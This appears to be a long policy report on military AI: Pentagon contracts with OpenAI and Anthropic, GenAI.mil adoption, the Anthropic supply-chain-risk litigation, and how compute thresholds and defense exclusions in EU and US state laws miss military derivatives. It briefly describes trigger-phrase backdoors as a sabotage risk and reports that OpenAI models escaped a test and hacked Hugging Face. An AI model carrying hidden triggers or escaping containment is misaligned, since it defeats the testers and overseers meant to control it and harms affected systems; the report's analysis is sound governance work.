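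OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. In the contract language that OpenAI published in February 2026, the restriction on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic wanted limits that sound similar, but it sought a prohibition that did not depend on what the law already required.

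### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil runs at Impact Level 5, so it is not a classified system. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. ChatGPT Mil and Grok joined Gemini there on August 31, 2026. OpenAI had expected to launch ChatGPT Mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil's approval followed months of security testing.

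Reported use has grown quickly:

| Date | Reported users |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million |
| July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million |
| September 2026 | More than 2 million in one week |

The first two figures come from *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026), which describes the 1.5 million as daily users. That is hard to believe, because Kelley reported a total of almost 1.7 million two weeks later, so nearly nine in ten users would have had to log in every day. The June figure was more likely a running total.

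The September figure (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*) is more impressive because it covers a fixed period. It amounts to about two thirds of the people with access. However, someone who asked one question counts the same as someone who used the platform all week, and some use may be compulsory. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring a product into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once.

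Accounts also conflict on whether users could build agents on the platform. An official complained to Vincent in September about being unable to do so, but a Navy photograph published with the same article shows a GenAI.mil team teaching sailors to build them in July. Perhaps some users did not yet have the tools.

### Did the Pentagon get "minimal refusal rates"?

OpenAI and the Pentagon say the "minimal refusal rates" wording came from a draft. OpenAI adds that it rejected the wording and the Pentagon removed it, so even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

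It is less clear whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause. Biddle found it in a contract version labeled P00003. Another document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none it received was marked as a draft. But a draft and a final version could both have carried the P00003 label, so the signature doesn't show which text the two sides agreed to. Without the signed text, OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unproven.

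The Pentagon had a practical reason to ask, because refusals would frustrate an officer planning an exercise. GPT-5.4 Pro, a public OpenAI model, refused more of WARBENCH's planning scenarios than any other model in the comparison. Some refusals may be correct, though, such as refusing to plan a strike on a hospital.

"Minimal" is also a poor specification because refusal rates depend heavily on the questions asked. The contrast between *ARMOR 2025* and the Army veterans' test of EdgeRunner 20B showed this. A useful contract would specify which questions the model should answer and which it should still decline.

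### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in fall 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the Pentagon insisted that it be allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it did not think Claude was reliable enough for the job when a mistake might kill people. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was never written to address. If the law had such gaps, a promise to obey it would not solve the problem. Amodei also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

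The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the military, rather than a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. If his account is accurate, this requirement is a serious practical problem, because a commander may not have time to call a company during an operation.

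Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in one operation. The court record doesn't show what worried the executive. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential goods, to compel it to provide Claude. The threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that the company was both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. But negotiations continued. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed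 Amodei that "we are very close here".

### Where the dispute stands

The Pentagon used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, and the cases went to different courts.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled mainly for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The law at issue in her case concerns an adversary who might sabotage a military system. In her view, it covers covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic.

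A federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25 under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a national security risk. At the May hearing, the judges who later formed the majority had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its supplier might be reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

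On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse based the prediction on a small sample of three major cases since 2018.

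For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. Even if Anthropic won its case completely, the Pentagon would not necessarily bring Claude back, because Judge Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose its suppliers.

The department has also nearly finished moving its classified work to other models. In September, Michael told reporters that work on Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting system, had moved months earlier and that the remaining tenth of all classified work would move by the end of the month. The Pentagon's removal order of early March had set a 180-day deadline, which passed at the start of September. Replacing a model on classified networks evidently takes about half a year, even when the defense secretary wants it done quickly.

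Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. He gave no test results, and he had a strong incentive to present the change as a success. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in February.

Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. Judge Lin's order cites April news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model offered for cyber defense.

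### What can a developer see or stop?

Once Claude is on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The evidence therefore does not support Michael's original case against Anthropic, which was that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Michael did not repeat the claim in his second statement to the court, and the government's lawyers later said that real-time access was not their true concern.

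They argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. This is technically possible, because a developer could train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular phrase, and testers who never tried that phrase could miss the problem. But any supplier of a closed model could do the same, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI. The government's argument therefore depended on whether it could trust the company.

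The same lack of access prevents Anthropic from checking whether the military obeys its terms. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the company's tools had been used in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A contractual ban has little force if the company can learn of violations only from journalists or business partners.

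OpenAI says its arrangement gives it more control. In February it described a deployment that would run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates and cleared employees who stay involved. The contract documents support part of this. OpenAI engineers will work inside the military, including at combatant commands, to help staff use its models, but the documents do not show whether the engineers may review conversations or report misuse to the company.

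A section of OpenAI's contract titled "System Oversight" might answer that question, but the government blacked out all of it. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the same customer, called the safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to judge whether he is right. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, which may include one.

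Every developer can still refuse to supply the next model, which gives it some influence because the copy in the enclave will fall behind newer ones. But the old copy keeps working, so a refusal cannot stop an operation already under way. Refusing also works poorly when the customer has several suppliers, which is why Michael wants more than one.

### Mistral and the French armed forces

France avoided much of this problem by choosing a domestic supplier and keeping control of the computers. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI that gives the services and several public research bodies access to the company's models and software. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement, and the models are to run on French infrastructure. The agency also has a classified supercomputer outside Paris for work that cannot leave a secure site.

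Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models and lets customers run some of its commercial ones on their own servers. The ministry can therefore fine-tune a model on its own documents, much as Orange and Ouest-France did with Mistral 7B, and keep the result if its relationship with Mistral ends. This independence leaves France with fewer models to choose from. Mistral's best models have generally trailed the leading American ones, though that may matter little for summarizing documents.

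A domestic supplier could still object to a military use, and French law would then govern the dispute. Mistral would find it harder than Anthropic to enforce an objection, because the ministry might already have the model's weights.

### Has anyone outside tested these editions?

No outside evaluator appears to have published a test of Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil, Gemini for Government or Grok for Government. WARBENCH and ARMOR 2025 tested commercial models, and their scores may not apply to the government editions. An edition that refuses fewer requests might comply with the laws of war less often, or it might comply just as often and be more useful.

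According to the California order, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test a Claude model by comparing its answers to realistic prompts with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations, which makes them more independent than a vendor's own benchmark. But the customer who wants the model in service also decides whether it passes, and the public sees neither the questions nor the scores.

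The Brennan Center for Justice doubts that the Pentagon has the data to check proprietary AI systems properly, and reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its testing of major weapons. Those cuts may not affect how chatbots are evaluated, but they make it harder to assume that someone is checking how a model performs once it is part of a weapon system.

The 2025 contracts rely partly on developers to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that such forecasts have so far had little evidence behind them. The forecasts are still useful because developers know their models best, but they do not replace outside testing.

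Such a test would not have to reveal secrets. Evaluators with clearances could ask the public and government editions the same unclassified questions and publish the differences in refusals, errors and legal compliance. They could keep a second, classified set of questions private.

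## Why do training-compute thresholds not register these models?

Adapting Salute-LLM took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 20,000 times less than the European Union's threshold and 200,000 times less than California's. This gap is the main reason, though not the only one, that such laws don't cover military derivatives. Lawmakers could also count the base model's training compute towards the adapted model. California appears to do this, yet whoever adapts the model still has no duties. The comparisons below set aside military exemptions and treat each derivative as an ordinary commercial model.

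### How the European Union counts

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever places it on the European market. Providers generally have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", they must also evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. The law presumes systemic risk when cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

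The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Above it, the Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose if it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Both thresholds are presumptions. The developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold.

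Any work the original developer does after pretraining starts, or that others do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, including later fine-tuning. The law firm Orrick notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that a separate test applies only to outsiders. An outsider becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the outsider doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

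Training compute grows with parameters times tokens, so under the one-third rule, someone who retrains all of a model's weights becomes a provider only after using more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. For Qwen3-8B, that threshold is 12 trillion tokens, about 112,000 times the size of SALUTE's collection of doctrine. For ChatBIT, EdgeRunner 20B and Salute-LLM, a third of the base model's training compute is roughly 850 to 1,150 times the FLOP used to adapt it.

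The European Commission made the rule relative because training a larger model on the same text takes more computing. It expected few modifications to qualify at first and described the criterion as "primarily forward-looking". It writes in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

The rule has some odd results. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a third of that is 1.3 × 10^25. An outsider could therefore use more compute than the systemic-risk threshold to modify the model without becoming a provider. For Qwen3-8B, a modifier who does not know the original training compute would face a limit 17 times lower than one who does.

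A more serious weakness is that very little training can change what a model will do. Removing its refusals, for example, could raise its systemic risk. The Commission ultimately asks whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it treats the one-third figure only as an indication. It promises to assess cases individually, so it could in principle pursue a case like this, but the FAQ gives little sign that it intends to.

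### California counts the model one way and its developer another

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* interprets this as cumulative compute.

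However, a person is a frontier developer only if that person has trained such a model, or started to, and has "used, or intends to use" enough computing to reach the threshold. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a defense contractor fine-tunes it with 10^21. On the cumulative reading, the contractor's version is a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But the contractor has used only 1/100,000 of the computing needed to be a frontier developer, so it has no duties.

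The contractor's version might not be a separate frontier model under the law. The law counts modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which might mean only those made by the original developer. The contractor falls outside the law on either reading.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. In the example, only the original company could have these duties. Its duty to report incidents covers "its frontier models" and begins when it discovers an incident, but it would be unlikely to discover one involving a contractor's copy on a classified network.

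California's legislators deliberately left out smaller developers. They wrote in the law's findings that they wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, but that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. A California State Assembly analysis describes amendments that removed foundation models below the compute threshold and took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered. The state's Department of Technology must instead recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

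### New York, Illinois and the revoked US order

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as the inspiration for similar laws in New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's legislature passed an earlier version of the state's RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Unlike SB 53, it explicitly covered distillation: a model distilled from a frontier model also counted if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. But the duties fell on developers that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on such training. A contractor that spent a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning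 or distillation would have been far below all these thresholds.

Later amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law. From January 2027, it will require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 will also require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). If Illinois defines those developers as California does, a contractor that only adapts models will escape the audits too.

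The 10^26 figure goes back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also required reports on computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that capacity would take about 44,000 B200 chips, whereas SALUTE used two or three.

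The order's general definition of a risky model was broader than its compute thresholds. It included models that someone "could easily" modify to perform dangerous tasks, so officials could consider possible adaptations before anyone made them. But the interim reporting duty depended on those thresholds.

### Would counting the base model help?

Lawmakers could fix the inheritance problem by counting a base model's training compute against whoever adapts the model. Most current military derivatives would still fall below the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, because their base models do too. The table uses the usual rule to estimate training compute for the larger models and the earlier estimates for the smaller ones.

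| Base model | Pretraining (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | One third of pretraining (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 7.5 × 10^22 | No | No | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.2 × 10^23 (assumed) | Yes | No | 7.3 × 10^22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | Yes | No | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | Yes | No | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | 1.3 × 10^25 |

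None of the six models reaches 10^26. DeepSeek-V3, whose family PLA units request most often in their tenders, used about a third of the European threshold of 10^25. The trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 used about 60 percent of it, including the pretraining of Kimi K2, the model it is built on. These estimates exclude training after pretraining, which would have to triple DeepSeek-V3's total or add about 70 percent to Kimi K2.5's to bring either model over 10^25.

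Government editions of closed models are a different case because the developer usually makes them. In Europe, the government edition and the commercial version count as one model, and in California, the compute the developer uses for fine-tuning counts toward its own total. The law can therefore treat two nearly identical military models differently depending on who did the last hours of training. The European Commission suggests that when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's API, control over the weights may help determine who made the modification.

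Even if compute were counted better, authorities would still need a way to learn that an adaptation exists. Neither SB 53 nor the European guidelines require anyone whose adaptation falls below the compute threshold to notify a regulator or the original developer. Anyone who downloads open weights can fine-tune them privately, and a rental of 166 chip-hours does not look unusual to a cloud provider. No filing would have revealed ChatBIT before its developers published their paper.

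### Claude models below 10^26

Some leading commercial models also fall below California's threshold. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers reach a given ability with less computing.

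The figure appears to cover all of the training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that it includes the stages after pretraining. Another user points out in a reply that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more.

A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, so the law would not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for it. A Claude Gov edition built on the same model would also stay below the threshold unless its extra training pushed the total above it. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it is still a frontier developer and has duties for that model.

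Europe's law handles this problem better. Its presumption of systemic risk starts at a compute threshold ten times lower, and a model that matches the most advanced ones can count as a systemic risk whatever its training compute. But the Commission would still have to find out about the model and assess it, which is the work a numerical threshold was supposed to reduce.

### A first filter, or the wrong measure?

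Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute was the best available first filter for general-purpose models, because it correlates with ability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. They accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not by itself determine what safety measures a developer must take. Instead, they proposed that models above a threshold get closer examination, starting with notification and tests.

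On this view, the filter is meant to find developers who create powerful new general abilities. Fine-tuning rarely creates many, so missing a military fine-tune is not necessarily a failure. Salute-LLM was slightly worse at general tasks than its base model, Qwen3-8B. If a regulator had already examined Qwen3-8B thoroughly, the doctrine and question-writing that turned it into Salute-LLM would have added little that a general safety test could detect.

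But this argument applies only if the base model exceeds the compute threshold, and the base models usually adapted do not. It also doesn't cover a derivative that is dangerous because of how it is used, such as a modest model that recommends targets.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds governments had written would probably fail to reduce risk. Small newer models were already beating much larger older ones. Better data, fine-tuning, retrieval and tools also improve a model with far less computing than pretraining, and some involve no training.

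Military adaptation supports much of this criticism. The Brazilian air force systems relied on retrieval alone, so adapting them took zero training FLOP. Commercial models provide similar evidence. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Most of that improvement must have come after pretraining. This is a stronger objection to thresholds that count only pretraining compute than to those in California and the EU, which count total compute, including later stages.

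Hooker's recommendations still included compute thresholds, but ones that move with the field, along with an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update the figures and add other metrics. The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than the papers' titles suggest, and concerns how much weight to give a measure that all three consider imperfect. The European Commission also calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

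For small derivative models, though, training compute loses the advantages that Heim and Koessler value. A run on tens of thousands of chips takes months to plan and needs a data center that outsiders can look for, while a run on three chips can start the afternoon it is planned and looks like any other rented job. California's Department of Technology, on its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, lists early determination, simplicity and outside verification among the criteria for its review. A definition with a compute threshold low enough to include military fine-tuning would do especially badly on outside verification.

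### Would another trigger catch them?

The table tests four alternatives on the three military derivatives, as if all three were subject to the same law.

| Trigger | ChatBIT | EdgeRunner 20B | Salute-LLM | Who else it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter's own training above 10^19 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anyone who rents one B200 for about three hours |
| Base model and adaptation together above 10^23 FLOP | No | Probably | Yes | Anyone who fine-tunes one of several hundred base models |
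| General ability equal to the most advanced models | No | No | No | Mainly leading developers |
| Developer that has trained a frontier model and has over $500 million in revenue | No | No | No | Only the largest developers |

Three hours on a B200 costs between $11 and $29 at the rental prices used earlier. A threshold that low would cover students and hobbyists but still miss a military system that relied on retrieval. One possible compromise is a separate threshold for models trained on military text, like the lower one the 2023 order set for biological models. But if that threshold were 10^23 FLOP of added training, SALUTE would fall below it by a factor of 200.

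Counting the base model's compute would put two of the three models above a 10^23 threshold, but not ChatBIT. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that figure, with another 126 possibly above it. Developers can build many models from each of these. Alibaba said in 2025 that they had made more than 100,000 from its Qwen family. A regulator would therefore receive an enormous number of filings, nearly all of them about customer service bots and similar products.

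Even the more modest proposal of lowering the thresholds for original developers is controversial. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers and favor rich laboratories. He compared that threshold with roughly 10^27 FLOP for leading models, but Kaplan's disclosure a few days later suggests that this comparison overstates the gap for most Claude models. His concern about smaller developers is still reasonable. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would regulate fairly benign models, and Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favors a narrow law whose definition of the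 frontier is updated as the field advances.

Capability tests come closer than compute thresholds to measuring what a model can do. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic proposes testing both a finished model's abilities and whether it can evade monitoring, and giving independent evaluators access. Such tests could identify a powerful base model even if it was trained with little compute, but they would not identify EdgeRunner 20B, whose general ability is nearly the same as that of gpt-oss-20b. A test built around military tasks might identify it, but evaluators would first have to know the model existed, and they would need experts with security clearances and questions that had not been used in training.

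Before releasing a model, developers can test how dangerous others could make it by adapting it. OpenAI did this with the larger gpt-oss model, fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and concluded that it still did not reach the company's "High" risk level. A regulator could require such a test for any strong open-weight release, which would cost far less than checking every derivative. However, the test shows only what someone could do by adapting the model, not which armed forces have adapted it. Results also go out of date as fine-tuning methods improve.

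Regulating companies avoids having to classify each model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating developers according to company features such as spending on AI research. Government editions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would then be covered whether or not they had crossed 10^26. But the rule would probably miss EdgeRunner AI, which is a small company. A rule aimed at frontier developers would also miss Lockheed Martin, despite its annual revenue of more than $70 billion. A rule based on revenue alone would cover Lockheed Martin, but it would also cover large banks and airlines that fine-tune chatbots.

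A law that covers a company also achieves little if the duties it imposes are narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident. The law mostly limits reportable incidents to those involving death, injury or catastrophic harm. OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

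Lawmakers could instead make the original developer responsible for derivatives. California tried this in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Under the bill, a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become a new covered model. Smaller fine-tunes would have remained derivatives of the original, and its developer would have had to take reasonable care that they did not cause critical harm. Critics objected that nobody can control what strangers do with downloaded weights. The bill would also have missed the base models in the table, because it used the same 10^26 threshold.

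The buyer is better placed than any of these regulators to know that a military derivative exists. A defense ministry could require every contractor and in-house team to register the base model, training data and test results before anyone uses an adapted model. The "AI bill of materials" that two House committee chairs proposed in November 2026 would supply part of this record. Filling in a form would take little time compared with the staff time a project already requires, and the Pentagon's repository of pretrained models would be an easy place to start. The register would have included TRACLM and Defense Llama, and it could also cover systems that use only retrieval. However, it would depend on the ministry enforcing rules against its own projects, and it would not give Washington any information about ChatBIT.

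## What do AI laws exclude for military and national-security use?

Some AI laws would not apply to a purely military model even if its training exceeded every compute threshold. The European Union and South Korea exclude AI made only for defense. California, New York and Illinois have no such general exemption, but they exclude lawful federal activity from the risks developers must manage.

### What Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act covers

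Under Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems marketed, supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private companies as well as ministries. It also covers systems not supplied in the EU if a European army uses their output, such as reports from a model hosted in the United States.

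Recital 24 explains how the word "exclusively" applies to systems with more than one use. The recital is part of the law's preamble, which guides courts but does not create duties by itself. If an army uses a civilian chatbot, the military use falls outside the law, but the developer keeps its duties for the civilian market. If a system is supplied for both an army and a police force, its provider has to comply with the law, but the army may still use the system for defense without following it.

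The law also applies when someone later uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily. Whoever uses it that way has to make sure the system complies.

### Does the exclusion cover models?

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from AI systems, and the military exclusion mentions only systems. A model is the trained network, such as Mistral 7B, while a system is a usable product that contains a model, usually with an interface and other software. For example, a chat tool that uses Mistral 7B to answer mechanics' questions is a system.

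If Mistral sells the same model to banks and to the French armed forces ministry, Article 2(3) excludes only the ministry's system from the law. Mistral must still meet its duties as the model's provider, such as publishing a summary of the training data.

It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a model that a company builds only for a ministry. Read literally, it covers only AI systems. The legislators wrote "AI systems or AI models" in the exclusions for scientific research and for development before release, so they could have included models here too. But Article 2(3) also bars the law from affecting member states' powers over national security. It would also be odd if a contractor could deliver a secret chatbot without following the law but had to comply when it delivered the same weights without an interface. A broader reading that covers models with no civilian version seems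 more likely to prevail, though the text leaves room for doubt.

The question may seldom arise. A model provider's duties begin when it places the model on the market, and a ministry that trains a model for its own use has not done that. Most contractors that fine-tune an existing model do too little training to count as its provider. The uncertainty mainly affects companies that pretrain new models for defense customers.

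### A dispute over private companies

Lawyers also differ over whether the exclusion can cover private companies. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice considered telecom companies required to store customers' data for national security. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, reads the judgment as limiting the national-security exception to purely governmental activities. If so, Article 2(3) arguably conflicts with case law that takes precedence over it.

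In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) draw a more modest conclusion from the same case, arguing that the EU treaties did not require the legislators to exclude national security or defense from the AI Act.

The modest conclusion is easier to defend because a legislature can choose not to regulate something within its power, and a contractor that voluntarily sells a model is in a different position from a phone company ordered to keep records. Vogiatzoglou writes that, until a case reaches the court, the European Commission and national authorities will oversee the exclusion, and practice may differ considerably between countries.

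### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" only in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The term otherwise covers the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain harmful acts without human supervision, or a model that escapes control.

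A large frontier developer therefore does not have to assess the danger of a lawful Pentagon cyber operation. The exception does not cover state police, foreign armies, or unlawful federal operations.

Some reporting duties remain even for federal work. Developers must report loss of control over a frontier model, or unauthorized access to its weights, if either causes death or injury. Neither duty depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. Both could apply to a government edition, but a developer that cannot see inside the classified enclave might never discover the incident.

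SB 53 also lets developers redact national-security information from the documents they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

The broadest concession is for federal contracts. Where SB 53 "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's federal contract, the contract prevails. A clause forbidding a company to reveal a model's existence would probably create such a conflict, because the company could not both obey it and publish a report on the model. The Pentagon could therefore exempt a developer from some duties by requiring secrecy in the contract.

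Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that New York and Illinois, like California, exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

Illinois's SB 315 may define developers differently from California's law. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which one chamber had passed, limited frontier developers to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies. If the signed law keeps that definition, the US Army would have no duties under it even if it trained a very large model itself. Like California's law, the earlier version let developers redact national-security information, but its main provisions did not include California's exception for federal contracts.

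### South Korea and the Council of Europe

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that Article 4(2) excludes AI developed and deployed exclusively for national defense or security, but only if a presidential decree designates the system. A contractor's military product is therefore exempt only if the decree covers it.

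In a report on AI in South Korea, APC (2025) lists the exclusion among the main controversies over the country's AI law, along with its weak penalties and the lack of any prohibited uses.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with more members than the EU, has drawn up a convention on AI. Constantino and van der Linden describe a December 2023 draft that would have exempted only the protection of "essential" national security interests. The final text drops the word "essential". Article 3 excludes national defense and lets each country decide whether to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security.

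Countries that exclude national security from their AI laws still have to respect international law, including human rights. Vogiatzoglou finds the national-security exception hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU member state, does not exclude national security.

| Type of exclusion | Where it applies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with only a military or security purpose | EU AI Act | The whole system, but not clearly the model inside it |
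| The same, if a decree designates them | South Korea | AI developed and deployed only for defense or security |
| A whole subject | Council of Europe convention | National defense, and national security if a country chooses |
| One source of risk | California, New York, Illinois | Lawful federal activity, when developers assess catastrophic risk |
| Secret details | California, Illinois | National-security information in published documents |
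| Conflict with a federal contract | California | Any duty that strictly conflicts with the contract |

### Are the exclusions justified?

The EU excludes military and national-security uses from its AI law mainly because the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. US states face a similar limit because the Constitution restricts their power to regulate federal operations.

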